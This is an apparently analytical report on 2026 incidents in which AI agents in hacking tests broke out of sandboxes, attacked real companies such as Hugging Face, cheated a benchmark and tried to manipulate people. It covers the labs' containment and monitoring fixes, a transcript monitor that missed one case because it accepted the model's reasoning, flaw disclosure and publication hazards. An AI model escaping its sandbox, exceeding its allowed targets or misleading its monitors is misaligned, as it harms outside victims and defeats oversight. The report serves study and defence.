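Most of the remedies follow from these causes. Since 31 August, Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, and it follows them too:

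- **Isolation.** Tests run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and the testers verify this before each one.
- **Trial escapes.** The model first tries to break out of the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
- **Solvable tasks.** Testers confirm that each task has a solution in principle.
- **Clear limits.** The instructions state which targets and actions the model may use, and tell it not to use the internet instead of telling it that no internet exists.
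- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the limits alerts a person and ends the run if the model crosses them.

The rule on clear limits addresses a specific mistake. Claude had been told it had no internet access, so it could treat every real system it encountered as part of the simulation. An instruction not to use the internet remains clear even if someone leaves a connection open.

Anthropic paused its outside cyber tests of pre-release models and, more briefly, its internal ones while it introduced these measures. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its new live monitor blocks escape attempts before they are carried out. Anthropic reports that this monitor reliably catches the behavior seen in the incidents, but a separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that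 everything was simulated.

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped all training based on it. The company now requires high-risk code to run in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It also now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On 27 June staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a good enough reason under the new rule.

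AISI promised finer control over network access, checks that tasks work as intended, and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Irregular disabled the scenario with the real company's name, expanded its manual review of transcripts and set up a team to challenge its own security assumptions. It also warned that hacking tests are difficult to monitor, because a monitor has to recognise an attack on the wrong address in a log full of attacks that the model is supposed to make.

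These measures would probably have prevented most of the known incidents. They are less certain to work against a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is better at breaking into hardened systems than the models in OpenAI's July test. Each organisation has also assessed its own fixes. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. This covers more than OpenAI's arrangement did, because METR may look beyond the period of the incidents.

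### How much a few cases can show

The incidents show that a hacking test can harm people outside it, but they are not enough to reliably estimate how often this happens. Agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs and in about 0.004% of the runs in Anthropic's first review, a nearly two-thousandfold difference. Much of the difference probably comes from the set-up. Every AISI run had open internet access and a difficult cyber range, while Anthropic's total also included runs without an open connection in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Neither figure predicts the risk of the next test, which may use a stronger model in a better sandbox.

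The cases are too few to rank the labs or their models. Anthropic suggested in July that its newer models might respond better when they realised a target was real, then found that the most encouraging example was partly due to luck. Mythos 5 looks worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's results, but hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ending hacking tests would not have prevented all of this conduct. OpenAI's agents first built a message board while working on ordinary training tasks. Willison has collected reports of OpenAI agents editing public wikis and Anthropic agents filling in visa forms on a US government website. Hacking tests make such behavior more dangerous because the lab instructs a capable model to attack something. But a lab that gave up these tests would still need most of the same containment and monitoring for training.

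The tests did reveal behavior that nobody had measured. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and AISI said it had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people this way. If the models had first behaved like this inside a company that had given them wide access to its systems, the harm could have been worse. Defenders of the tests can fairly count this discovery as a benefit, but the testers were not looking for it, and Hugging Face and the other victims suffered some of the harm.

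Evaluators now test for the same behavior in simulations. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a test and found that the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These tests put no outsider at risk, but they are harder to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

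## What happens to the flaws that models find

A model that breaks into real software during a test may exploit a flaw that nobody knew about. The testers then have information that could protect the software's users or help someone attack them. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or a deadline. This practice developed when skilled people found flaws one at a time, but AI models now find them much faster than the makers can fix them.

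### How coordinated disclosure works

The process has six steps:

1. The finder sends the maker a private report that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
3. The maker's programmers write a repair, called a patch, and check that it breaks nothing else.
4. Meanwhile, a deadline runs. When it expires, the finder may publish even if there is no patch.
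5. The maker releases the patch with a public notice, and the finder publishes the details then or a little later. The flaw usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in an international catalogue.
6. Users install the patch.

Users are exposed until they install the patch. Publishing a patch can increase the risk for users who are slow to install it, because attackers can study the patch to work out what it repairs. For open-source software, the maker is often a few volunteers, known as maintainers.

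Security researchers argued for decades about whether to report flaws privately at all. Supporters of full disclosure, which means publishing everything immediately, had seen companies ignore private reports or threaten the people who sent them. They believed that publication forced companies to act and let users protect themselves in the meantime. From 1993, they could publish on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Opponents replied that full disclosure showed criminals how to attack before users had any defence. In 2001, Scott Culp of Microsoft called it "information anarchy".

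A deadline gives each side part of what it wants, since the maker gets time to write a patch but can't bury the report. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team founded in 2014 to find zero-days, made 90 days the best-known deadline by enforcing it against large companies. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* describes the resulting quarrel with Microsoft in 2015. Google had published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch. Google soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for patches that were nearly ready.

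In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the industry's longstanding convention as disclosing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives early. The 90-day period is a compromise with no deeper basis. It rests on the assumptions that few other people will find the same flaw within three months and that the maker isn't dealing with hundreds of other reports.

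### When a test creates a duty to disclose

Most hacking tests create no duty to report flaws, because the flaws are planted or, as in ExploitGym, already public. But a model can also find new flaws during a test, as GPT-6 Astra did with two browser zero-days, so testers who use real software can't assume they have nothing to report.

New flaws are much more likely when the target is a current product with no planted weakness. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes challenges where a model must attack such a product, such as a phone, router or database with its normal defences, to achieve a goal like reading the owner's contacts. In one challenge, a model combined several flaws in a mobile device in a new way and got access to private information. Irregular is reporting its first findings to the products' makers.

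Solving a challenge doesn't always mean finding a new flaw, since some FrontierCyber challenges use old versions of software with known flaws. GPT-6 Astra's 86 solutions may therefore include far fewer than 86 zero-days. A failed attempt can also reveal a flaw that the final scores don't show. Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a test phone, and the phone's browser shouldn't be able to detect it. If the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

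After the maker has published and patched a flaw, a challenge built on it no longer measures whether a model can discover it. Irregular can keep the old version to test exploitation, but it needs new targets to test discovery. Evaluators therefore have some reason to delay their reports, so a lab that pays for such a test should agree with the evaluator in advance on who will report new flaws and how soon.

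In most cases the duty to report a flaw comes from professional norms, and the law requires more of a product's manufacturer than of whoever finds the flaw. Since 11 September, according to the news site TNW (2026), the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are already using. A lab that finds an unexploited flaw in another company's software usually has to rely on its own policy. OpenAI published one in June 2025 and explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected such disclosure to become necessary as AI systems improved.

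### OpenAI's reports to JFrog

OpenAI had to use that policy after its July test. The package service that its agents attacked ran Artifactory, JFrog's product for storing and distributing software packages. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that the agents had taken over the service, more than a week after it happened, and then reported the flaw to JFrog. To disclose flaws promptly, a lab has to review what its agents have done soon after they act.

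In its technical report, OpenAI explains that the agents later escaped to the internet through a separate Artifactory flaw. The company had also reported that flaw by 21 July, according to the announcement quoted in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

On 27 July, JFrog wrote that OpenAI had disclosed the flaws "responsibly and immediately". The next day, Willison (2026) noted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for the repaired version credited OpenAI with eight CVEs. *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, from it-daily, pointed out that neither company had yet confirmed which of the published flaws the agents had used.

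About three weeks passed between the first report and publication, far less than the usual 90 days. These dates support JFrog's praise, which is weak evidence on its own because JFrog was presenting the episode as a successful collaboration. Reporting the first flaw still did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents got out through the other one.

JFrog's customers also had to install the new version on their own servers, and they may not have had long to do it. In September, *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that attackers had started using another Artifactory flaw within days of its publication. Nobody has established a link between that flaw and OpenAI's findings.

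### Project Glasswing and its ledger

Deliberate searches find far more flaws than tests do. The largest public record comes from Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview. The partners search their own software, and Anthropic scans open-source projects. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels.

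Outsiders can't check most of that total, because companies often fix their own products quietly. Partners also worked under confidentiality agreements at first. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says that Anthropic later let partners share findings with other companies, governments, maintainers and the public. Such sharing matters when one partner finds a flaw in a component that hundreds of other companies use.

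The open-source work is easier to follow. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard, which gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages overlap only partly, because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside review.

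Anthropic also keeps a ledger of individual findings. Each entry begins as a hash, a string of characters that a program calculates from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but changing them would produce a different string. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the details and anyone can check them against the hash. The ledger partly answers Schneier (2026), who complained in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it and that almost nothing had been patched. But no one can tell from a hash whether an unpublished finding is serious, or even real.

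The harshest review, the security firm VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), found only 217 ledger entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports another 4,866 flaws that were reported to maintainers but not marked fixed, and 193 not yet reported. By this measure, maintainers have fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

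The dashboard's figure of 629 patches gives about 12%. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this larger number includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The larger number is the better measure of repairs. Both percentages are somewhat unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic added thousands of entries after early September and the 90 days had not run out for many of them. Still, even 12% is low for a programme in its seventh month.

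Some of VulnCheck's other criticisms are weaker. It treats the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that others are finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the number mostly shows poor sorting. VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% true-positive rate. That rate is hard to compare with the number of fixes, because it covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms reviewed and counts real flaws that a maintainer does not intend to fix. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial reason to question a competitor's claims, although its basic counts match Anthropic's.

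### How many of these flaws do attackers use?

VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. It knows of attackers using two of them, or 0.45%. One is a flaw in the publishing software Ghost that lets a stranger read the database through SQL injection, as in the example of the shop's search box.

Attackers have always ignored most recorded flaws, many of which are hard to reach or offer little benefit. Patrick Garrity, who wrote VulnCheck's review, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that the number of recorded flaws had risen sharply while the number that attackers used had not grown from year to year.

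Garrity takes the low count of exploited flaws as evidence of hype. It does weaken the claim that AI-found flaws have already caused a wave of attacks. But a successful disclosure programme would also keep exploitation low, because it gets flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. The count also leaves out undetected attacks and the thousands of findings that Anthropic hasn't published. It mainly shows that the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much danger a search has removed.

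### Why fixes fall behind

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within their 90-day window, some maintainers had patched flaws without announcing it, and the programme was adding work to an overloaded system. The first reason has weakened with time, but the third has held up. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down.

Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Companies have patched their own code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to open-source projects usually relying on volunteers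 for fixes.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly a shortage of fixers becomes a problem. Suppose a group of projects receives 500 valid reports a month and can fix 300. The backlog grows by 200 a month and reaches 2,400 after a year. If the maintainers take reports in order, one that arrives at that point will wait 2,400 / 300 = 8 months. More generally, after t months the wait is:

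200t / 300 = 2t / 3 months

The wait passes 90 days after about four and a half months. A finder who sticks to the 90-day rule will then start publishing flaws that nobody has had time to repair. Reducing the reports to 300 a month would stop the backlog from growing but leave all 2,400 unrepaired. To clear it within another year, the finder would have to cut reports to 100 a month.

Incorrect reports lengthen the queue because maintainers spend time checking them. Suppose it takes an hour to check a report and another hour to fix a real flaw. If every report is correct, 600 hours of work produce 300 fixes. If half the reports are wrong, maintainers have to check two for every flaw they fix, so each fix takes three hours and the same 600 hours produce 200 fixes.

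Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and analysed 34, according to Poireault. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. An earlier check of Anthropic's scanner found a much lower rate of invalid reports. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged only one to be invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, said Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better.

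These results can all be right. People have searched curl's code for years, so few easy flaws remain in it, and a model biased toward finding flaws may report a harmless oddity as one. The larger sample is better evidence of average quality, but it contained only findings already rated high or critical.

A backlog of minor flaws is tolerable if maintainers can pick out the dangerous flaws and fix them first. Inflated severity ratings make this harder, because an urgent label doesn't help maintainers set priorities when nearly every flaw has one. Cornelißen cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

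### Should a lab slow its search?

Human review used to be Anthropic's main bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. Maintainers get the information sooner but have to check it themselves. To limit this burden, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The unreviewed findings also have no compulsory 90-day deadline.

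The argument for slowing down is that listing a flaw doesn't protect anyone. It takes up maintainers' time, and the list becomes worth stealing. Anthropic holds tens of thousands of unreviewed candidate flaws, and confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. Someone who stole that list could skip most of the work of finding targets.

The flaws exist whether or not the lab looks for them. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by roughly half a year, so criminals may soon be able to find the flaws that Claude finds today. If the lab stopped looking, maintainers would know about fewer flaws, but their software would be just as weak. Finding more flaws also lets the lab report the worst ones first, if it can identify them.

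The lab can keep searching for flaws while limiting what it sends to maintainers. It should report ordinary flaws at the pace the maintainers set, but make an exception for any flaw that attackers are using or could easily use against many people. It can also shift its searching to projects where someone is ready to fix what it finds. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, and later fixed 271 flaws in a single version. The same volume would have been useless to two volunteers. When a project has no spare capacity, the lab should stop searching it for minor flaws until it does.

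Anthropic's new policy adopts part of this approach. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* promises to avoid sending large numbers of findings to a project without first trying to agree on a pace. But the policy also shortens the deadlines for flaws reported from 1 January 2027:

| Type of flaw | Time before publication |
|---|---|
| Critical or high severity | 30 days |
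| Other | 45 days |
| Already used by attackers | 7 days |

Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another seven if attackers are already using the flaw. If a fix comes first, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are also getting faster, and a large company can meet them. They work badly when there is a backlog. In the example above, the wait passes 30 days after six weeks. Anthropic would then have to extend its deadlines repeatedly or expose users who have no patch. It has hesitated to enforce even the longer deadline. In June, VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed 90 days without being revealed. That may have protected users, but makers who learn that a deadline is flexible have less reason to hurry. The agreement on pace will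 therefore matter more than the number of days.

Labs can also help with the repairs. In March, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others funded $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers sort reports and fix flaws, which the Atlantic Council called a genuine start. In August, Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security, including patching. But credits pay for model use, and the scarcest resource is the attention of people who understand the code.

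For now, AI-written patches don't remove that need. Security researchers at 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious, complicated flaws. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports that the models rarely produced a complete repair. They often blocked only some of the ways to reach a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine repairs, and newer models may do better. But a patch that only appears to work is dangerous, because people will assume the flaw is fixed and stop working on it.

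### When a government wants to keep a flaw

Governments don't always want flaws fixed. An intelligence agency can use a zero-day to spy on a foreign government or a terrorist group, and loses that ability when the maker releases a patch. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The White House published the current rules for this process in November 2017.

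An agency that discovers or acquires a previously unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and also protects government systems, runs the secretariat that handles submissions. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a review board decides, by vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and from departments such as Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and the Treasury.

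The board considers how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and how disclosure would affect companies and foreign relations. The rules favour disclosure unless there is a clear overriding interest in secrecy. If the board chooses to disclose, the government aims to tell the software's maker within seven business days. If the board chooses secrecy, it reviews the decision every year. Outsiders can't judge how well this works because the government reported disclosing 39 flaws in fiscal 2023 but did not publish the number it kept.

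The best-known failure predates these rules. The NSA had a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, the WannaCry worm used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

AI strengthens the case for disclosure, because a secret flaw is useful only while nobody else finds it. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. That estimate was for discovery by human researchers. If several labs, and later anyone with an open-weight model, can search the same code, rediscovery should be much more likely.

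An intelligence agency that helps test models has a conflict of interest. It has specialists and knowledge of real attacks that few others can offer, but it may want to keep secret any zero-days the tests uncover. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the design of AISI's Zero Energy range, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Nothing suggests that it kept any flaw from that work secret. In the United States, Computing reported that the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, has confirmed that it uses Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems. Hospitals and businesses also run much of the software in those systems, so someone has to decide whether to tell the software's suppliers about each flaw.

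The equities process offers only partial protection. Under its rules, agreements with private companies may restrict what the government can disclose, so a badly written testing contract could keep a flaw secret without the board choosing secrecy on the merits. A lab that accepts an agency's help should keep the right to report every new flaw to the maker by a fixed date. That works if the lab holds the test records, but if the agency runs the model on its own classified network, the lab may never learn what the model found.

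## What to publish about a test

A hacking test may uncover flaws, and it also gives the testers scores, records of each attack and methods for getting better performance from the model. They may also have built tasks that others could reuse. They then have to decide who may see all this. Publishing lets outsiders check a lab's claims and prepare for new kinds of attack, but it can also help attackers.

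### How true information can do harm

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Four of his categories are useful for thinking about hacking tests.

A data hazard comes from specific details that someone can use, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or a working exploit. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled person needs. Sometimes learning that something can be done is enough. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, repeats the saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible.

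An attention hazard arises when someone points out a dangerous possibility that is already public. Attackers must search through many options to find good ones, so a defender who lists the worst weaknesses saves them work. A template hazard comes from an example that others can imitate, such as a successful firm's way of organising itself. The full record of an attack could serve as a template because it shows the order of steps and how the attacker recovered from mistakes.

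Bostrom did not try to weigh these dangers against the benefits of publishing. He also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller when the British government tried to ban it in the 1980s. A lab that has published hacking scores for every earlier model could draw attention in the same way by withholding one. It should therefore decide what to publish before it sees the results.

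### Sorting what a test produces

The outputs of a test differ a great deal in how much they would help an attacker:

| Output | Main hazard | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Idea: rivals and attackers learn what is possible | Warn defenders and allow comparisons |
| Task descriptions | Attention: they point to promising targets | Help readers interpret a score |
| The tasks themselves | Data: developers can train models on them | Let outsiders repeat the test |
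| Transcripts | Template: others can copy the attack | Reveal cheating and set-up errors |
| Working exploits | Data: attackers can use them on unpatched systems | Prove that a flaw is real |
| Elicitation methods | Template: they may work on other models | Show how hard the testers tried |

Scores are usually the safest part of a test to publish. The first lab to show that a model can take over a company network gives its rivals useful information, but the tenth adds very little. However, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that pre-release results could lead a competitor to rush its own product. It suggests that labs tell one another when a model has crossed a high threshold and withhold the details until release.

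Transcripts need more care because they can contain passwords or details of unpatched flaws. Someone has to remove these before publication, which is a lot of work when a single transcript runs to millions of tokens.

### The release of ExploitGym

ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, is a good test of these distinctions because its developers published the tasks as well as the results. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as the video tool FFmpeg, 185 from the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system.

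Each task gives the agent the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn this into an attack that runs unauthorized commands, and prove that it worked by reading a protected flag. A second AI agent then checks whether the attack used the intended flaw. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attacks. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

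The researchers gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the developers' filters and the usual software defences switched off. They then repeated the successful attacks with the defences on. The three best models did as follows:

| Model | Flags captured | Captured through the intended flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
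| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |

The other models solved at most 15 tasks as intended, and none of those attacks survived the defences.

Labs should publish test results both with and without their filters. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks without OpenAI's filters, but when the researchers switched the filters on and used ordinary instructions, the filters blocked every attempt. Reporting only the 120 would exaggerate what a customer could do with the product, while leaving it out would hide what an attacker could do after getting past the filters.

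*When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) reports that the first public version of ExploitGym contains 869 of the tasks. The release also includes the software for running a model on them and scoring the result, under a licence that lets others reuse the code.

Wang and colleagues justify the release mainly by noting that the flaws came from public sources and that the software's makers had already patched every one. They promise to withhold any new flaw or technique until a patch exists or 90 days have passed. They also argue that defenders need exploits to judge how serious a flaw is and whether a protection works. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of the Berkeley centre behind the benchmark, adds that defenders should start treating AI agents as potential attackers when they assess their own security.

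This is a good answer to the worry about the flaws themselves, because an attacker gains little from old flaws that were already public, although some users will not have installed the patches. It is a weaker answer to the worry that developers will train hacking models on the 869 tasks, a risk the paper's ethics statement doesn't discuss. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had warned about such use of test datasets three years earlier.

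Releasing ExploitGym has also let outsiders compare models on the same tasks, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Chinese company Z.ai all use it. But a public test becomes less accurate once its tasks or solutions enter training data. ExploitGym had some protection at first because nobody had written exploits for many of its tasks, but that protection weakens whenever someone publishes one.

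### The creator's warning

Jingxuan He of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the benchmark's creators, spoke to Bloomberg in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Star carried the interview as *Creator of test that OpenAI models tried to cheat sounds alarm*. The researchers had expected models to look for shortcuts and had built a way to detect them, but until then the cheating had stayed inside the sandbox and the files supplied with the test. Jingxuan He called the attack on another company "a very clear signal for everyone" and wanted a new testing regime with more secure evaluation software.

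The interview also revealed that copies of public tasks can be left open to anyone on the internet, a problem that has little to do with what attackers can learn from the tasks. CyberGym, an older benchmark from the same group, has 1,507 tasks, and Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, part of a UK government library of AI tests, explains how to download them all. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents got into a customer's sandbox on the cloud platform Modal, and Axios reported that the customer's account held something associated with CyberGym. Jingxuan He did not know who had set up that copy, but said that anyone on the internet could reach it.

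Once a team publishes a hacking exercise, it can't control how others host it, but it can make the safe set-up the default. ExploitGym does this by blocking internet access except for installing software from approved sources. That restriction would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI's agents escaped by attacking a service that did a similar job.

### When any one holder can publish

Wang and colleagues could agree on what to release, but often several people hold the same dangerous information and any of them can publish it alone. Suppose ten people have a copy of an exploit that would do more harm than good if published. Each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly believing that publication would be beneficial and publishing it. The chance that all ten keep it private is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that someone publishes it. The same calculation gives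 the chance of at least one success in repeated attempts at a hacking task.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic holder decides for everybody, because the others cannot take the information back once it is published. This happens even though nobody in the example is selfish and the holders are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic.

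One of the historical cases that Bostrom and colleagues discuss is the hydrogen bomb. By the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the magazine was wrong, but the four governments' restraint did not keep the mechanism secret.

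Giving every holder a veto creates the opposite problem. If publication would do good and each of the ten has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65% chance that someone blocks it. A vote works better in both cases:

| Rule for ten holders | Harmful item gets out | Useful item stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 65% | Almost never |
| Everyone must agree | Almost never | 65% |
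| At least six must agree | 0.01% | 0.16% |

These figures apply only if the ten make their mistakes independently. Security researchers read the same papers and share many opinions, so a real vote would be less reliable. If all ten always reached the same judgment, the chance of a mistake would be 10% under every rule.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that holders share their reasoning where they can. When they can't, each should require a larger expected benefit before publishing, and the requirement should rise with the number of holders. In one of their models with two holders, each should publish only if the estimated benefit is at least about half the typical error in such estimates. With four holders, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the typical error.

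*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act alone often do good. It also notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. The hacking incidents of 2026 partly support the objection. Google confirmed Gemini's break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would have let the company stay silent.

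The unilateralist's curse is a good reason for restraint with working exploits, since one person's mistaken decision to publish could arm any number of attackers, but it is a poor reason to hide an accident, because the people who want secrecy are often those responsible for the accident.

### What secrecy can hide

Supporters of full disclosure have long complained that secrecy protects careless software makers, and the same complaint applies to labs. A lab that keeps its test methods secret could stop after a few attempts, report a low score and call the model safe.

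Outsiders have found weaknesses without needing a working exploit when labs gave them other details to check. The Princeton researchers could criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for allowing too few attempts because they knew how many each company had allowed. VulnCheck could count how few of Anthropic's reported flaws were marked as fixed because Anthropic had published a ledger.

Secrecy also makes true claims harder to believe. After OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Willison found the word "marketing" 81 times in one online discussion of the incident. Hugging Face had already reported the attack independently, so it was unreasonable to suspect that this announcement was marketing. People have better grounds for suspicion when a lab announces a frightening score without supporting evidence.

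Outside evaluators can check some claims without making the sensitive material public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a double-blind arrangement in which the evaluator cannot access the model's parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. This makes it harder for the evaluator to leak the model or for the developer to prepare it for the tests. The public still has to trust the evaluator, but that is better than trusting the lab's assessment of its own product.

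### The cost of a classified benchmark

The US government has chosen much stricter secrecy for its new voluntary tests of frontier models. It has classified the benchmark used to decide whether a model's hacking ability is advanced enough to count. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that some secrecy may be unavoidable, because attackers could use a detailed benchmark to evaluate or improve their own systems.

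Keeping the details of tests secret hurts people who have to rely on the results. A hospital choosing between two models would not know which tests each had been through, what counted as a pass or which model did better. Small developers may struggle to tell whether the rules apply to them. Researchers can't check whether the government treats companies consistently, which matters because large labs have closer ties to the government and saw a draft of the framework before it was final.

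On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for a public framework. They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

The same division would suit the tests. Attackers could learn a lot from the tasks, so the government has a good reason to hide them. It has much less reason to hide the general skills it tests, the time and tools it allows, or a broad grade for each model. It could also publish a hash of the tasks before testing begins, as Anthropic does for individual flaws. When it later retired and released the tasks, anyone could check that it had not changed them to favour a particular company.

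### How much to reveal about elicitation

Elicitation methods are the hardest output to classify, because readers need to know something about them to interpret a score. Bengio and colleagues say that an evaluation report should document the elicitation procedure, the version of the system, the test environment and what counted as success. The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), warned that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, rather than just testing for them, "could be sensitive to share". The same passage noted that a company or country may have an interest in warning others about a system that criminals around the world could misuse.

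A lab can meet most of both demands by publishing how much effort it put into a test without explaining every technique. For example, Berkeley RDI reported that Mythos Preview's successes on ExploitGym rose from 127 to 204 when the researchers extended the time limit from two hours to six. A reader needs to know the time limit to interpret either number, but doesn't need the agent's exact instructions or the program that ran it.

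Some techniques, such as allowing the model more attempts, are already common knowledge, and a lab gains nothing by hiding them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* advises particular caution with methods that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. By that standard, a lab should keep private a new training method that doubled a model's success at writing exploits, even if it publishes the resulting score.

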